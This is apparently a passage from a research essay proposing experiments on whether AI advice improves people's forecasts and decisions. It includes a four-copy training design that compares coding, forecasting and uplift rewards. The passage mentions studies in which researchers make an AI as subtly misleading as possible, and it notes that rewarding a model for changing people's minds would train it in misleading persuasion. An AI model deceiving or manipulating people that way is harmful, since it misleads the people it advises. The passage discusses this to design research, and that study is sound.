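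**Experiments on arguments.** Finnveden's last proposal is to study which arguments and conversations with AI lead people to the truth, using forecasts one to twelve months ahead. In some studies, an AI would help people as well as it could, while in others researchers would make it as subtly misleading as possible and see whether people noticed. If people made terrible forecasts, they would have reason to distrust similar advice about the more distant future, where nobody can check the answer in time.

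Such a study should measure how much more an AI's arguments raise people's belief in true claims than in false ones. Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than at persuading them in general. Suppose an AI's arguments raise belief in true claims by 20 percentage points and in false ones by 15, an advantage of 5 points. A new format that changes those figures to 18 and 5 makes the AI slightly less persuasive about true claims but raises the advantage to 13 points.

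This proposal does best on the tests because it starts from the mistakes people make. Debate has improved people's accuracy more consistently than AI judges' accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on the judge being a person. People's blind spots probably change more slowly than models do, although a stronger model could find new ways to mislead people.

AI companies already fund related work on supervising models. However, Finnveden suspects the results may differ between finding a flaw in computer code and answering politically charged questions, such as how the United States and China should handle advanced AI. Outside money could make the most difference on the political questions. It should also come soon, because researchers can test a model on past events by hiding recent text from it, but they can't do the same with people, who remember what happened.

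The same experiments also show which misleading arguments work. Rewarding a model only for how far people changed their minds would train it to use those arguments.

### A decisive experiment

The most informative experiment would change only the training signal. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) is a small precedent because it compares trained, untrained and control versions of the same 14-billion-parameter models. The trained version of one model made excellent forecasts (Brier scores below 0.05) on 33% of questions, compared with 23% for the other two versions. It also made very bad forecasts (scores above 0.5) slightly more often, on 8.5% of questions compared with about 7.5%. An average score would not show those extra failures, which matter to someone who has come to trust the model.

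A full experiment would go as follows:

1. Make four copies of one base model and leave one of them as it is.
2. Using equal computing power, train one copy on coding tasks, one on forecasting questions with known outcomes, and one with an uplift reward that also penalizes exaggeration.
3. Assign people at random to one of the four copies or to no AI, without telling them which copy they have. Ask them to make forecasts and choices in fields that the training did not cover.
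4. Have each copy attempt those same questions alone, and then long agent tasks such as repairing software or handling a company's orders.
5. Put an untrained copy in the person's place and give it each copy's advice.
6. Repeat everything with the next generation of the base model.

The researchers should give the forecasting copy its evidence, because doing its own research during training would also teach it to act. Comparing it with a fifth copy that does its own research would show how much this matters. The uplift copy could train mostly with simulated people based on real conversations, but the final test must use real people. The researchers should report both computing power and cost, because copies trained with equal computing power may not cost the same.

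| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| The forecasting copy helps people more than the coding copy does and gains much less on agent tasks | Rewarding judgment favors people |
| The forecasting copy gains about as much as the coding copy on agent tasks, and helps people no more | Better judgment flows equally into agents |
| The copies hardly differ, or the next base model matches them all without special training | General progress matters more than the reward |
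| Only the uplift copy helps people more than the coding copy does | The reward has to score the person's decision |
| The uplift copy's advice helps the stand-in model as much as it helps people | Even rewards based on people's decisions produce advisers for agents |

The result could easily be mixed. The forecasting copy might help people twice as much as the coding copy does and perform equally well on agent tasks. That would shift the balance toward people without making agents any worse. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would count.

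Someone who mainly fears capable agents should look only at the results on the agent tasks. They should compare the forecasting copy with the untrained copy if a laboratory plans to add forecasting to its usual training, or with the coding copy if forecasting would replace some of the coding.

A small model may not behave like the most advanced ones, so a leading laboratory would eventually have to repeat the experiment on its own systems. In-house testing also can't settle what buyers will do, so the laboratory could offer all four copies to customers at the same price and count how many use each one as an adviser and how many as an agent.
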